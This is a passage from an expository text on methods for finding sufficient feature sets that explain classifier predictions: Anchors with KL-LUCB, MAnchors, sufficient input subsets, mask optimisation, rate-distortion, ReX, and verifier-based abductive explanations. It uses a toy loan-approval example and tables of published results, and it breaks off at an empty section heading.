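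Ribeiro and colleagues solve the problem with KL-LUCB, an algorithm that Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan published in 2013. For each candidate it keeps an estimate of the precision, together with a lower and an upper bound between which the true precision probably lies. To find a single best rule, it works as follows:

1. Take the rule with the highest estimate (the leader) and, from the remaining rules, the one with the highest upper bound (the rival).
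2. Draw one copy for each, run the classifier on both, and update the estimates and bounds.
3. Stop if the rival's upper bound is above the leader's lower bound by no more than a tolerance ε. Otherwise go back to step 1.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the leader's true precision is then within ε of the best candidate's. To find the best ten rules, the algorithm compares the most doubtful rule in the current top ten with the most promising rule outside it. The rest of the procedure is the same.

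The tolerance is unrelated to the ε in aLIME's objective. Ribeiro and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.1, so a rule with a true precision of 0.89 can take the place of one with 0.98. A tolerance this large does little harm when choosing which rules to extend, but it is much too loose for accepting a final rule, so the algorithm tests each surviving rule against τ separately. The rule is an anchor if the lower bound on its precision is above τ, and it is not if the upper bound is below τ. If τ lies between the bounds, the algorithm keeps drawing copies until τ falls outside them.

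### A complete search

Suppose again that one in ten of the drawn applicants lives in postcode P, half have a high income, and half have a clean record, and that these features are independent. The applicant has all three.

In the first round the candidates are {postcode}, {income} and {no default}, with true precisions of 1, 0.55 and 0.55. The algorithm has room for ten rules, so it keeps all three. Only {postcode} passes the test against τ, and it becomes the best anchor so far, with a coverage of 0.1.

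In the second round, the algorithm extends these rules by one condition. Both {income, postcode} and {no default, postcode} have a coverage of 0.05, below the 0.1 of {postcode}, the best rule so far. The algorithm discards them without testing their precision, which is safe because adding conditions never increases coverage, so no rule built from them could beat the current best. The remaining pair, {income, no default}, has a coverage of 0.25 and a precision of 1, so it replaces {postcode}. In the third round, the only candidate is the rule with all three conditions, and its coverage of 0.025 is too small. The search therefore returns {income, no default}, whereas aLIME would have stopped after the first round with {postcode}.

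### How many samples does it take to accept a rule?

The "KL" in KL-LUCB refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how surprising an observed share p would be if the true share were q:

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The lower bound rises above τ once the number of samples times KL(observed precision, τ) exceeds a confidence term. The simplest form of this term is ln(1/δ), which is about 3.00 when δ = 0.05. If τ = 0.95 and the prediction stays the same for 99% of a rule's copies, KL(0.99, 0.95) is about 0.0247. Dividing 3.00 by this gives a little over 121, so accepting the rule takes 122 samples.

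The next table shows the same calculation for other observed precisions, along with the number that a Hoeffding bound would require with the same confidence term.

| Observed precision | Samples with the KL bound | Samples with a Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 59 | 600 |
| 0.99 | 122 | 937 |
| 0.97 | 614 | 3,745 |
| 0.96 | 2,659 | 14,979 |

The KL bound needs far fewer samples than a Hoeffding bound because it takes into account that yes-or-no results vary very little when nearly all of them are "yes". A Hoeffding bound allows for the same spread at 99% as at 50%. The table also shows that a rule just above the threshold can take thousands of samples, while far fewer are needed to accept a rule that never fails or to reject a poor one (14 are enough at an observed precision of 0.75).

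The real confidence term is larger than 3.00 because the algorithm tests many candidates and rechecks the bounds after each new sample, and each check is another opportunity for error. Dividing the 5% risk equally among 100 candidates would raise the term to ln(100/0.05), or about 7.6, and the rule with an observed precision of 0.99 would then need 308 samples. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that KL-LUCB can need a very large number of samples to separate two similar candidates. They suggest increasing ε or δ, or capping the number of samples. Each of these saves time by weakening the guarantee. With their settings, every explanation in the 2018 paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

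### Reusing earlier rules

Those times were for models that are small by current standards. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, measured an average of 513 seconds per explanation for Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Sampling takes most of that time, and Anchors starts it again for every input. Their method saves work by starting from a rule it found for an earlier, similar input.

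MAnchors stores an unfinished rule from each full search, taken when its precision reached 0.8. Such rules are short and general, so they are more likely to be useful for other inputs. For a new input, the method looks for the most similar earlier input. If none is similar enough, it runs the ordinary search. Otherwise it adapts the earlier input's stored rule in two steps. The "horizontal" step replaces each condition with the most similar feature of the new input. For example, if the stored rule for "This is the best movie that I've ever seen" contains "best", the rule for "He was really nice today and helped me a lot" might start from "nice". The "vertical" step then adds conditions in the usual way until the rule's precision reaches 0.95.

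| Model and task | Anchors (seconds) | MAnchors (seconds) | Speed-up | Fewer samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, income | 8.51 | 4.02 | 2.11× | 54% |
| Neural network, income | 0.23 | 0.12 | 1.87× | 51% |
| Boosted trees, income | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1.76× | 46% |
| Random forest, sentiment | 32.10 | 18.92 | 1.69× | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B, sentiment | 513.06 | 58.70 | 8.74× | 87% |
| YOLOv8, images | 61.34 | 31.91 | 1.92× | 47% |

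The speed-up is largest for large language models, because almost all the running time goes into querying them. With Gemma 2 2B, a smaller language model, the speed-ups were 4.56 and 2.91 on two other text datasets. The faster search produces slightly worse rules. For Llama, average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09, and average length rose from 4.34 to 5.39 conditions. A borrowed condition may not suit the new input, and the search then has to add others. Yu and colleagues chose the settings that gave the largest speed-up while keeping the average change in coverage under 10% and in length under 25%, so a user who wanted shorter rules could give up some speed to get them.

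Their runs also used δ = 0.6, which they describe as the default for Anchors. By their definition, this requires only 40% confidence that a rule reaches the precision threshold. Ribeiro and colleagues published results with δ = 0.05. Both methods used the same value, so the speed-ups are fair, but both would take longer at δ = 0.05.

### Drawing the altered copies

The steps above assume a perturbation distribution. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the features in the rule fixed and take all the other values from one randomly chosen row of the dataset. These values are consistent with each other because they come from the same row, but they may not fit the fixed ones. For example, if a rule fixes "relationship = husband", the other values can come from a woman's row.

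Numerical features are usually divided into ranges first, because a condition such as "income is exactly $41,250" would apply to almost nobody. One anchor from the 2018 paper predicts a bad loan for any credit score of 649 or less. Another predicts a good loan for a score between 649 and 699 combined with a loan of $5,400 to $10,000.

The search can fail when rules fix ranges instead of exact values. A rule that matches the input exactly has a precision of 1, so a search over exact values always succeeds in principle, but two people in the same ranges may receive different predictions. Seldon's documentation for Alibi, an open-source library that includes Anchors, warns that in some cases no rule reaches the precision threshold. Alibi then returns the rule with the highest coverage among those that fell short, so users should check the reported precision before they call the result an anchor.

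For text, the 2018 paper replaces words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. Alibi can also replace words with "UNK", a placeholder for an unknown word, or use a language model such as BERT to fill the gaps, either all at once or one at a time so that each new word fits those before it. For questions about an image, aLIME kept the image unchanged and generated new questions with a simple language model that chooses each word based on the previous one.

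The search needs only a yes-or-no result for each copy, so it can also explain parts of more complicated outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a system that translates English into Portuguese, where the translation of "this" depends on the gender of the noun it refers to. They asked why "Esta" appeared in one translation and found the anchor {This, is, question}, which matches the grammar because the Portuguese word for "question" is feminine.

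For images, Alibi can cover the missing superpixels with another picture, as in the zebra experiment, or fill each one with its own average colour. *GANchors* (2019) makes more realistic copies with a generative model, a network that produces new images resembling its training data. Ribeiro and colleagues say their image perturbations gave some insight, but concede that they do not let users compare the explanations of different images.

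Changing the perturbation distribution can change the anchor even when the input and classifier stay the same. For the lender, the search returns {postcode} when half of the drawn applicants live in postcode P, but {income, no default} when only one in ten do. When nearly all do, Alibi can return the empty rule, which its documentation describes as possible with very imbalanced data. An anchor is therefore incomplete without the perturbation distribution used to find it.

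### What the standard code does to text

*A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) is the first theoretical analysis of Anchors on text. It uses the code that Ribeiro and colleagues released and finds two differences from the 2018 paper. First, the code minimises the anchor's length by default, as aLIME did, because calculating coverage takes a lot of computation and often requires a collection of documents that the user doesn't have. Second, it replaces words with UNK instead of similar words, and each word outside the candidate rule has an independent 50% chance of replacement. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), a follow-up by the same researchers, notes that replacing words with UNK can generate meaningless sentences that mislead the classifier.

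To make the mathematics tractable, Lopardo and colleagues studied an exhaustive version of the algorithm that checks every possible rule. They also assumed that the classifier's only input is how often each word occurs, weighted by how rare the word is in the collection. On short restaurant reviews, the exhaustive version and the standard code produced very similar anchors for five kinds of model. The number of words in both anchors divided by the number in either ranged from 0.87 to 1. On longer Yelp reviews, this ratio ranged from 0.68 to 1.

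In one of their results, a word drops out of the explanation because the review repeats it. Take a classifier that returns "positive" only if a review contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor is {very, good}. If "good" occurs once and "very" occurs m times, a copy under the rule {good} keeps its prediction unless UNK replaces every "very". This happens with probability 1/2ᵐ, so the precision of {good} is 1 − 1/2ᵐ. With four occurrences of "very", the precision is 0.9375, just below the threshold. With five, it is 0.969, just above the threshold, so "very" is no longer needed in the anchor, although the classifier depends on it exactly as before. In 100 runs of the standard code at each count, the anchors changed as the theory predicted, apart from some random variation.

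In this example {good} is an anchor but not a sufficient set, since a review without any "very" gets a negative prediction. The result also depends on Anchors replacing each occurrence of a word separately, whereas LIME removes all occurrences together. If Anchors did the same, {good} would have a precision of 0.5 however often "very" appeared in the review, and both words would stay in the anchor. Repetition on this scale is unusual in short reviews, but some words in the Yelp reviews occur more than ten times.

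The analysis is more reassuring for linear classifiers, which add up a contribution from each word and return "positive" if the total is above zero. Under fairly mild conditions, the exhaustive algorithm adds words to the rule in order of their coefficients, adjusted for rarity, starting with the largest positive one and stopping when the rule is precise enough. An anchor for such a model is therefore the top of a ranked list of weights, and it contains much the same information as an attribution, plus a cutoff.

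Lopardo and colleagues tested this on logistic regression models, running the standard code ten times for each positive review. They compared every anchor with the same number of words from the top of the ranking:

| Reviews | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB films |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positive predictions | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Model's probability below 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Model's probability below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

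The agreement is good when the model is unsure but poor when it is confident, because a confident prediction stays the same even when many words are removed. Many equally short rules then pass the test, and the code picks among them more or less at random. For neural networks, the researchers replaced the coefficients with the gradient for each word. The overlap was between 0.45 and 0.76 over all reviews, and between 0.68 and 0.83 where the model's probability was below 0.75. Someone with access to the network's gradients could therefore predict much of the anchor without sampling, at least when the network is unsure.

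### Long, unstable and conflicting rules

Near a decision boundary, however, hardly any rule passes. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a nine-condition anchor for a man in the Adult data whose predicted probability of an income above $50,000 was only 0.57. His record has twelve features, and the rule fixes his age range, education, marital status, occupation, relationship, race, sex, country and low capital loss. It leaves out only his type of employer, working hours and lack of capital gain.

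Anchors for rare classes also apply to few inputs. A rule's precision times its coverage is the share of all drawn inputs that satisfy the rule and receive the prediction. This can't exceed the share of inputs that receive the prediction at all. If a classifier assigns only 1% of the drawn inputs to a class, an anchor for that class with a precision of 0.95 has a coverage of at most 0.01/0.95, or about 1.05%, regardless of how the search is done.

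Users may also get a different rule each time they run the algorithm. Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, repeatedly explained the same cases from COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. With the input unchanged, Anchors produced an average of 7 different rules per case. When they added noise too small to change the prediction, the average rose to 10, and on two other datasets it was 6.8 and 14. Their own method gave between 1.1 and 1.5 rules under the same noise.

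Some of this variation is harmless, because a prediction can have many minimal sufficient sets and each run may find a different one. Other variation comes from errors. Lopardo and colleagues showed that the exhaustive algorithm never includes a word the model ignores in an anchor, yet in one of their tests the standard code included the irrelevant word "indie" in four anchors. They attribute this to the code's approximate search.

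Anchors for different inputs can also contradict each other if one predicts approval, another predicts refusal, and some applicant satisfies both. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this unlikely, because anchors are highly precise and their procedure for choosing which anchors to show the user favours rules with little overlap. If it did happen, they would alert the user and perhaps raise τ. In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025), Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva reran the 2018 experiments and used a logic solver to check whether any input could satisfy two anchors with different predictions. They found conflicting anchors for every dataset and model they tested.

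Users may not encounter conflicts often, however. The solver excluded contradictory values of a single feature, such as a length of both 17 and more than 30, but it could still count a combination that no real person has. High precision also limits how common conflicts can be. If two anchors for opposite predictions each have a coverage of 0.1 and a precision of 0.95 under the same distribution, each is wrong on 0.5% of all drawn inputs. At least one must be wrong wherever they conflict, so they can conflict on at most 1% of inputs. But for anyone in that 1%, one of the two rules gives a false assurance, and the person can't tell which from the rules alone.

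## How are sufficient sets found by deleting words or masking pixels?

Anchors draws many randomly altered copies of the input for every rule it tests, so it is slow and can return a different rule each time. A simpler approach is to replace whatever is removed with a fixed filling, such as grey for pixels or an average word for text. A single call to the classifier then tests whether a set of features is sufficient with that filling, and the result is always the same. A set that passes has baseline sufficiency, meaning that it is sufficient only for the chosen filling.

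### Deleting one feature at a time

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, look for small sets of this kind, which they call sufficient input subsets. They assume that the classifier makes its decision when a score, such as the probability of a class, reaches a threshold τ. Their filling is the average value of each feature in the data. The algorithm has three steps:

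1. Try removing each remaining feature by itself and note the score. Permanently remove the one whose loss leaves the score highest. Repeat until no features are left, and record the order.
2. Put the features back in reverse order, so that the last survivor returns first. Stop when the score reaches τ. The restored features are a sufficient input subset.
3. Remove this subset from the original input. If the score of the rest still reaches τ, start again from step 1 with what is left.

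Suppose the toy lender gives a score of 0.9 to anyone in postcode P, 0.8 to anyone else with a high income and no past default, and 0 to everyone else. The threshold τ is 0.7, and a removed feature counts as absent. For an applicant with all three features, removing the postcode lowers the score to 0.8, while removing either of the others leaves it at 0.9. The algorithm therefore removes the income and the clean record first. The postcode is left until last and meets the threshold alone, so the first subset is {postcode}. The other two features still score 0.8 together, so a second pass returns {income, no default}. The applicant learns both grounds for her approval, whereas an anchor search returns only one.

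Starting with an empty set and adding features would work less well, because neither a high income nor a clean record raises the score by itself. A search that adds the most helpful feature at each step would have no basis for picking either. Backward selection starts with both present and measures how the score changes when one is removed.

However, the subsets can't share features. For example, both minimal sufficient sets for the refused applicant with a low income and a past default contain her address. If the filling comes from an approved applicant, the algorithm finds one of these sets but can't find the other, because the address is already used. Carter and colleagues chose separate subsets to keep the computation manageable and the list short enough to read.

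With p features, the first round tries p removals, the next p − 1, and so on, for a total of p(p + 1)/2 calls to the classifier, which is on the order of p². A 100-word review takes 5,050 calls, and a handwritten digit of 28 × 28 pixels takes 307,720. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels would take about 1.26 billion. Finding k subsets multiplies the number of calls by up to k. A graphics processor can run all the calls in a round together, and a later variant, Batched Gradient SIS, uses gradients to remove many pixels at a time.

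The algorithm deletes everything before it restores anything because the score can fall below the threshold τ and then recover. In one image of a handwritten 9, the score first dropped below the threshold of 0.7 while many pixels remained, but a smaller set later in the sequence scored 0.704. Input reduction, a related method that deletes words only while the prediction stays the same, would have stopped at the larger set.

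Using only one filling also limits what the algorithm can guarantee. No single feature can be removed from the final set, because the algorithm tried removing each one just before the score fell below τ for the last time, and every removal left the score below τ. But removing two features together might raise the score to τ again. If sufficiency required the score to stay at or above τ for any values of the other features, the failure of every single removal would also rule out removing several at once.

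### How short are these sets?

Carter and colleagues trained an LSTM, a neural network that reads text word by word, to predict a reviewer's rating of a beer's aroma from the review. They extracted subsets for strongly positive and strongly negative predictions. For comparison, they ranked the words in three other ways and added words from the top of each ranking until the score reached the threshold. One ranking used LIME, and another used integrated gradients, an attribution method that accumulates gradients between a neutral input and the real one. The third used the effect of removing each word alone.

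| Ranking | Median share of the review | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| Backward selection | 3.9% | 17.3% |
| Each word removed alone | 5.1% | 18.3% |
| LIME | 7.2% | 84.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7% | 89.7% |

The test favours backward selection, the only one of the four methods that repeatedly checks the score of what remains. LIME was also at a disadvantage because its sampling deleted words from the text instead of replacing them with the average word. The most useful comparison is with removing each word alone, which takes only p calls and produced sets not much longer than those from backward selection.

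Short sets aren't necessarily correct, so a second experiment, on DNA, is more informative. Carter and colleagues examined 422 networks, each predicting whether a particular protein binds to a stretch of 101 DNA bases. Biologists already know the patterns these proteins bind to. The subsets matched the known patterns significantly better than explanations from the other methods. This supports the method as long as the networks had learned those patterns, which their accuracy suggests but doesn't prove.

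The researchers also trained a convolutional network, which detects short local patterns, on the beer reviews. Its error was almost the same as the LSTM's, but the words sufficient for one network were typically not sufficient for the other. For the convolutional network, general praise such as "delicious" or "very nice" was often sufficient, although it might refer to the taste instead of the aroma.

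### Optimising a mask

Deleting pixels one by one is impractical for photographs, but anyone with access to a network's gradients can adjust all the pixels at once. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, use a mask that gives each pixel a value between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept). In what they call the preservation game, they look for the mask m that minimises

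λ × (sum of the mask values) − (class score of the masked image).

The number λ is the amount that each kept pixel adds to the total. The method starts from an initial mask and repeatedly changes its values in the direction that lowers the total. This took 300 rounds, compared with the 5,000 altered copies that LIME used. Because each step is small, the method can settle on a mask that is better than similar masks but not the best overall.

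The result depends on λ, and nothing about the classifier determines the right value. Suppose the best mask that keeps 10% of a photograph scores 0.80, and the best one that keeps 25% scores 0.95. If the penalty for keeping the whole image is λ = 0.5, the totals are 0.05 − 0.80 = −0.75 and 0.125 − 0.95 = −0.825, so the larger mask is selected because its total is lower. If λ is 2, the totals are −0.60 and −0.45, and the smaller mask is selected.

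An optimiser with this much freedom can also exploit quirks of the network. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the method was supposed to hide the evidence for a pole, but added sharp artificial edges to the sky and left the pole in place. To prevent this, they compute the mask at low resolution, penalise abrupt changes in it and shift the image slightly at random. They also prefer blur to noise or a constant colour, because it creates fewer sharp edges.

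That example came from the deletion game, where the goal is to find the smallest region whose removal makes the score collapse. Such a region is a contrastive set, not a sufficient one. Most of the published examples come from this game, yet Fong and Vedaldi describe the parts it found, such as a Pekinese dog's face, as "minimally sufficient". Blurring the face stopped the network from recognising the dog, but this doesn't show that the face alone would be enough. The two games can also give regions of very different sizes. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that deletion generally selects fewer pixels, since destroying the evidence for a class takes fewer than preserving it. For the lender's first applicant, the sufficient set is the smaller one, because keeping one feature preserves her approval but preventing it requires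 changing two.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, remove the price λ by fixing the size of the mask instead. For each area a, they find the smooth mask of that size with the highest class score. They then take the smallest area whose score is at least Φ₀, which they set to the score of the untouched image:

a* = min { a : score of the best mask of area a ≥ Φ₀ }.

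With an exact solution, no smaller mask could reach Φ₀. In practice, the researchers tried six areas from 5% to 80% of the image and searched each by gradient descent, so a smaller mask might still reach it. The guarantee also applies to one class's score before the network converts its scores to probabilities, so the masked image could keep that score while another class overtakes it.

Below the chosen area, the score rose as the mask revealed more of the image for 98.45% of the validation images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. But part of an image can score higher than the whole. In one photograph of a porcupine, the best 15% did so, presumably because the rest contained evidence against the class.

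### Limiting the average change

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, return to random filling and limit how far the score moves on average. For a set S, they define the expected distortion as

D(S) = average of ½ (f(x) − f(y))²,

where y keeps the values of the input x on S and has random values elsewhere. The best explanation is the smallest set with D(S) ≤ ε. The name comes from data compression, where one accepts a limited error in return for a smaller file.

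For a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1, every changed prediction contributes ½, so D(S) is (1 − precision)/2. A precision of 0.95 therefore corresponds to a distortion of 0.025, and finding the smallest set is the same problem as finding the shortest precise rule in the 2016 version of Anchors. With graded scores, distortion no longer depends only on how many predictions change. A fall from 0.52 to 0.48 may reverse the decision but adds 0.0008 to the distortion, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.60 adds 0.076 and may leave the decision unchanged.

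Macdonald and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest sufficient set is extremely hard in the worst case, even for yes-or-no features with uniformly random filling. An algorithm has to search through the possible sets and, for each, work out how many fillings keep the prediction. Finding a set close to the smallest is also hard. With d features, keeping the entire input gives a set at most d times too large. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α) for any α between 0 and 1. When α is close to 0, this is hardly better than keeping everything. Anchors therefore can't guarantee the shortest rule, however it samples.

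Their practical method gives each pixel a relevance s between 0 and 1, mixes its original and random values in that proportion, and minimises D(s) + λ × (sum of s), where λ is again the penalty on relevance. To avoid sampling, they estimate the distortion by tracking the mean and variance of the signals from layer to layer, assuming the signals follow a bell curve. In tests on 50 images from each of two datasets, they began with random images and restored the original pixels in order of relevance. On handwritten digits, their method reduced the distortion faster than the other methods tested, including LIME. On colour photographs, it reduced the distortion fastest for the first few pixels, but other methods did better once more pixels had been restored.

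*In-Distribution Interpretability for Challenging Modalities* (2020) replaces the framework's noise with content from a network trained to fill gaps plausibly, and *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) extends the framework to any model whose gradients are available.

### Searching an image part by part

ReX (Causal Responsibility eXplanations) needs no gradients. It divides a photograph at random into four parts and tests every combination of them, with the remaining parts covered by a constant value. It then divides the parts that help preserve the class and continues the search inside them. By default, ReX repeats this process from 20 different starting divisions. It then ranks all the pixels and restores them to a blank image in that order until the original class returns.

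The ranking uses a quantity from the philosophy of causation called responsibility. In *You Only Explain Once* (2023), if one part of the image is enough to preserve the class, each pixel in that part has a responsibility of 1. If the smallest sufficient combination has five parts, each pixel in those parts has a responsibility of 1/5. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) defines the exact version as 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the pixel, or 0 if no explanation contains it. For the lender's first applicant, the postcode would have a responsibility of 1, and her income and clean record would each have ½.

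Calculating exact responsibilities is not feasible for a photograph, so ReX approximates them. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of model calls on the order of 2ˢnN, for s parts per division, n pixels and N starting divisions. The number of calls grows linearly with the number of pixels, whereas for backward selection it grows quadratically. The paper also describes "complete" explanations, which must preserve the class when shown alone and change it when removed from the original image.

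The final step checks the predicted class directly, so the pixels are certain to be sufficient when the rest of the image is filled with the constant value. They are only approximately minimal, because a mistake in the ranking can add unnecessary pixels. The class only has to score higher than the others, so the classifier's confidence in it can be very low.

### Do different networks need the same pixels?

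*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) uses ReX to compare 15 image classifiers, three from each of five families, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The Inception, ResNet and ConvNext families are convolutional, while ViT and EVA are transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another. The table gives the range of average set sizes within each family and the models' accuracy on the 500 photographs with known labels.

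| Family | Share of the image in the set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNext | 5.0–8.1% | 88.0–89.4% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 89.0–89.4% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% | 87.2–90.0% |
| ResNet | 13.4–14.4% | 82.8–84.2% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 80.0–84.0% |

The differences between families were statistically significant, as were those within every family except Inception. The sets also differed in location. Kelly and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. When they compared the best model from each family, the coefficient ranged from 0.14 (EVA and Inception) to 0.30 (ConvNext and ViT).

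Part of this low overlap comes from the difference in the sets' sizes. If a set covering 5.4% of an image lay entirely inside one covering 23%, their coefficient would be only 0.38. A difference in location also doesn't prove that two networks use different evidence. ReX reported only the highest-ranked set for each network, so two networks could share the same alternatives and differ only in which one ranked first.

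When a model was wrong, its sufficient set was larger by about 2.6% of the image area, after allowing for differences between models. Kelly and colleagues suggest that set size could be an additional check on a prediction. But the effect is small compared with the differences between models, and they acknowledge that its practical value may be limited.

They are more concerned about the small sets. They call the large models "myopic" and suggest that these may be overfitted (too closely adapted to their training data). Their data also support a less worrying explanation. A mostly blank image is an out-of-distribution input for all these networks, and a network that handles blank areas better will need fewer pixels, regardless of which pixels it uses in an ordinary photograph. The models with small sets were mostly the more accurate ones, but they also differed in their training data and input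 size, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

### One pass, or a whole class

All these searches start from scratch for each input. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) instead trains a second network, the selector, to produce the mask. Training takes time, but afterwards each new image needs one pass through the selector instead of hundreds of rounds of optimisation, which is fast enough for video. The selector learns what usually works and can be wrong about a particular image. Running the classifier once on the masked image tests whether the selected region is sufficient with that filling, but not whether a smaller region would be.

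Other researchers combine many local explanations into one for a whole class. Carter and colleagues group similar subsets from different inputs, and one group from the beer reviews contained combinations of "grapefruit", "mango" and "pineapple". Pixels are harder to group because the same beak appears in a different place in every photograph. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, solve this by naming the parts:

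1. For each image, they find several minimal sets of superpixels that keep at least 90% of the class score while blur replaces the rest.
2. They match each superpixel to a similar region in a small collection of labelled photographs, which turns the set into a list such as {head, wing, beak}.
3. They choose the list that accounts for the most images, set those images aside and repeat until every image has a list.

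The result is a list of alternatives, such as "head and wing and beak, or head and tail". On 158 ImageNet categories, the matching gave superpixels the right part name about 84% of the time. A list covers an image if those parts were sufficient in that image, but another bird with the same parts might belong to a different class. Rathore and Tadepalli note that one explanation may hold for several classes. Such cases would lower an anchor's precision, but they don't affect Rathore and Tadepalli's coverage figure.

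### What does each method guarantee?

| Method | About the prediction | About the size |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient input subsets | Score reaches τ with the average filling | No single feature can go |
| Preservation mask | Nothing until one checks the masked image | Depends on λ |
| Extremal perturbation | Class score is at least the original with blur | Smallest area found among those tried |
| Rate-distortion | Estimated average change under random filling is small | Depends on λ |
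| ReX | Same class with a constant filling | Approximately minimal |
| Trained selector | Nothing until one checks the masked image | None |
| Part-based lists | At least 90% of the score with blur, in each image | Minimal in superpixels, not in pixels |

A set that is sufficient for every allowed value of the other features is also sufficient for any one filling and for any average over them, but the reverse doesn't hold. Suppose an applicant outside postcode P has a high income and a clean record, and the filling for a missing income is "high" because most applicants have a high income. His clean record alone then preserves his approval under this filling, but the lender would refuse him if his income were low. If all combinations of the other features are equally likely, his clean record preserves his approval only three times in four.

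## Can the invariance be proved instead of sampled?

Even if thousands of random fillings leave the prediction unchanged, another could change it. But a trained classifier is a fixed formula, so a program can analyze all the possible values at once instead of trying them one by one.

An abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set for which such a program has proved that the prediction stays the same for every allowed value of the other features. Abduction is reasoning from an observation back to something that would account for it. Here the observation is the prediction, and the explanation is a set of facts about the input that guarantee it. Some researchers call an abductive explanation a sufficient reason or a prime implicant explanation. An implicant is a combination of conditions that guarantees a logical formula is true, and it is prime if no condition can be removed without losing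 that guarantee. The two prime implicants of the toy lender's formula, postcode OR (income AND no default), are the first applicant's two minimal sufficient sets.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) credits the prime implicant version to Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), who used it to explain Bayesian network classifiers. It takes the definition of an abductive explanation from Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), who also showed how to compute one for a neural network.

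### Deleting features with a verifier

The usual algorithm needs a verifier, which either proves that the output cannot change within a stated set of inputs or finds a counterexample. It works as follows:

1. Fix every feature at its value in the input.
2. Release one feature, so that it may take any allowed value along with the features already released, and run the verifier.
3. If the verifier proves that the prediction cannot change, leave the feature free. If it finds a counterexample, fix the feature again. Then try the next one.

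With n features, this takes n runs of the verifier. One pass is enough, because a feature that had to stay fixed earlier cannot become unnecessary later, when fewer of the others are fixed.

The applicant has a high income, no past default and an address in postcode P. If her income is released first, her clean record and postcode still guarantee approval, so the explanation can omit income. It can also omit the clean record, because the postcode alone guarantees approval. Releasing the postcode as well leaves no feature fixed, and the verifier finds a refused applicant, so the postcode must be kept and the explanation is {postcode}.

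If the postcode is tried first, it can be released, because her income and clean record guarantee approval without it. The income then can't be released, because the lender refuses people outside P with a low income, and the clean record can't be released for a similar reason. This order gives the explanation {income, no default}.

Both answers are correct and minimal, and which one she gets depends only on the order in which the features are tried. Four of the six possible orders give {postcode}. Trying the least important features first is sensible, but Boumazouza and colleagues point out that this is circular, because the explanation was supposed to show which features are important.

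For a neural network, the verifier can't check the inputs one at a time, since a feature such as income has too many possible values. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) describes how Ignatiev and colleagues instead rewrite the network as equations and inequalities. The network's arithmetic is linear except for the ReLU, a step that leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For each neuron with a ReLU, a yes-or-no variable records which case applies. A general-purpose solver then searches for an input that keeps the fixed values but gives another class at least as high a score. If no such input exists, the fixed features are sufficient.

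In the worst case, the solver has to consider every combination of ReLU states, and a network with 64 ReLU neurons has 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 18 billion billion. Solvers avoid checking most of them, but the solving time still rises steeply as the network grows. On a heart disease dataset with 13 features, Queiroz and colleagues measured 10 seconds for a batch of explanations when the network had two hidden layers of 16 neurons each, 70 seconds with three layers, and 3,318 seconds with four.

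### Proofs within a small distance

The wider the range of each feature, the more neurons can switch between their two states, so methods for larger networks usually let the free features vary only within a small distance ε of their original values. Boumazouza and colleagues use ε = 0.05 for handwritten digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a free pixel in a digit can get lighter or darker by at most 5% of the full range. In the zebra experiment, by contrast, random images covered everything outside the kept regions.

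This weakens the explanation a great deal. Suppose the lender counts any income above $50,000 as high, and an applicant outside P with a clean record earns $60,000. If his income may vary by at most $5,000, the verifier will prove that income can be left out of the explanation, even though the lender would refuse him at $45,000. The proof is valid, but it only covers changes of up to $5,000, and a sufficient set is supposed to hold whatever his income is.

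If no change within ε alters the prediction, the empty set is sufficient and the explanation contains no features. Boumazouza and colleagues exclude such inputs from their averages. A short explanation may mean that the network uses few features, or only that changes within ε rarely affect its prediction. A set that is sufficient for one ε is also sufficient for any smaller ε, but may not be sufficient for a larger one.

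### How hard are these problems?

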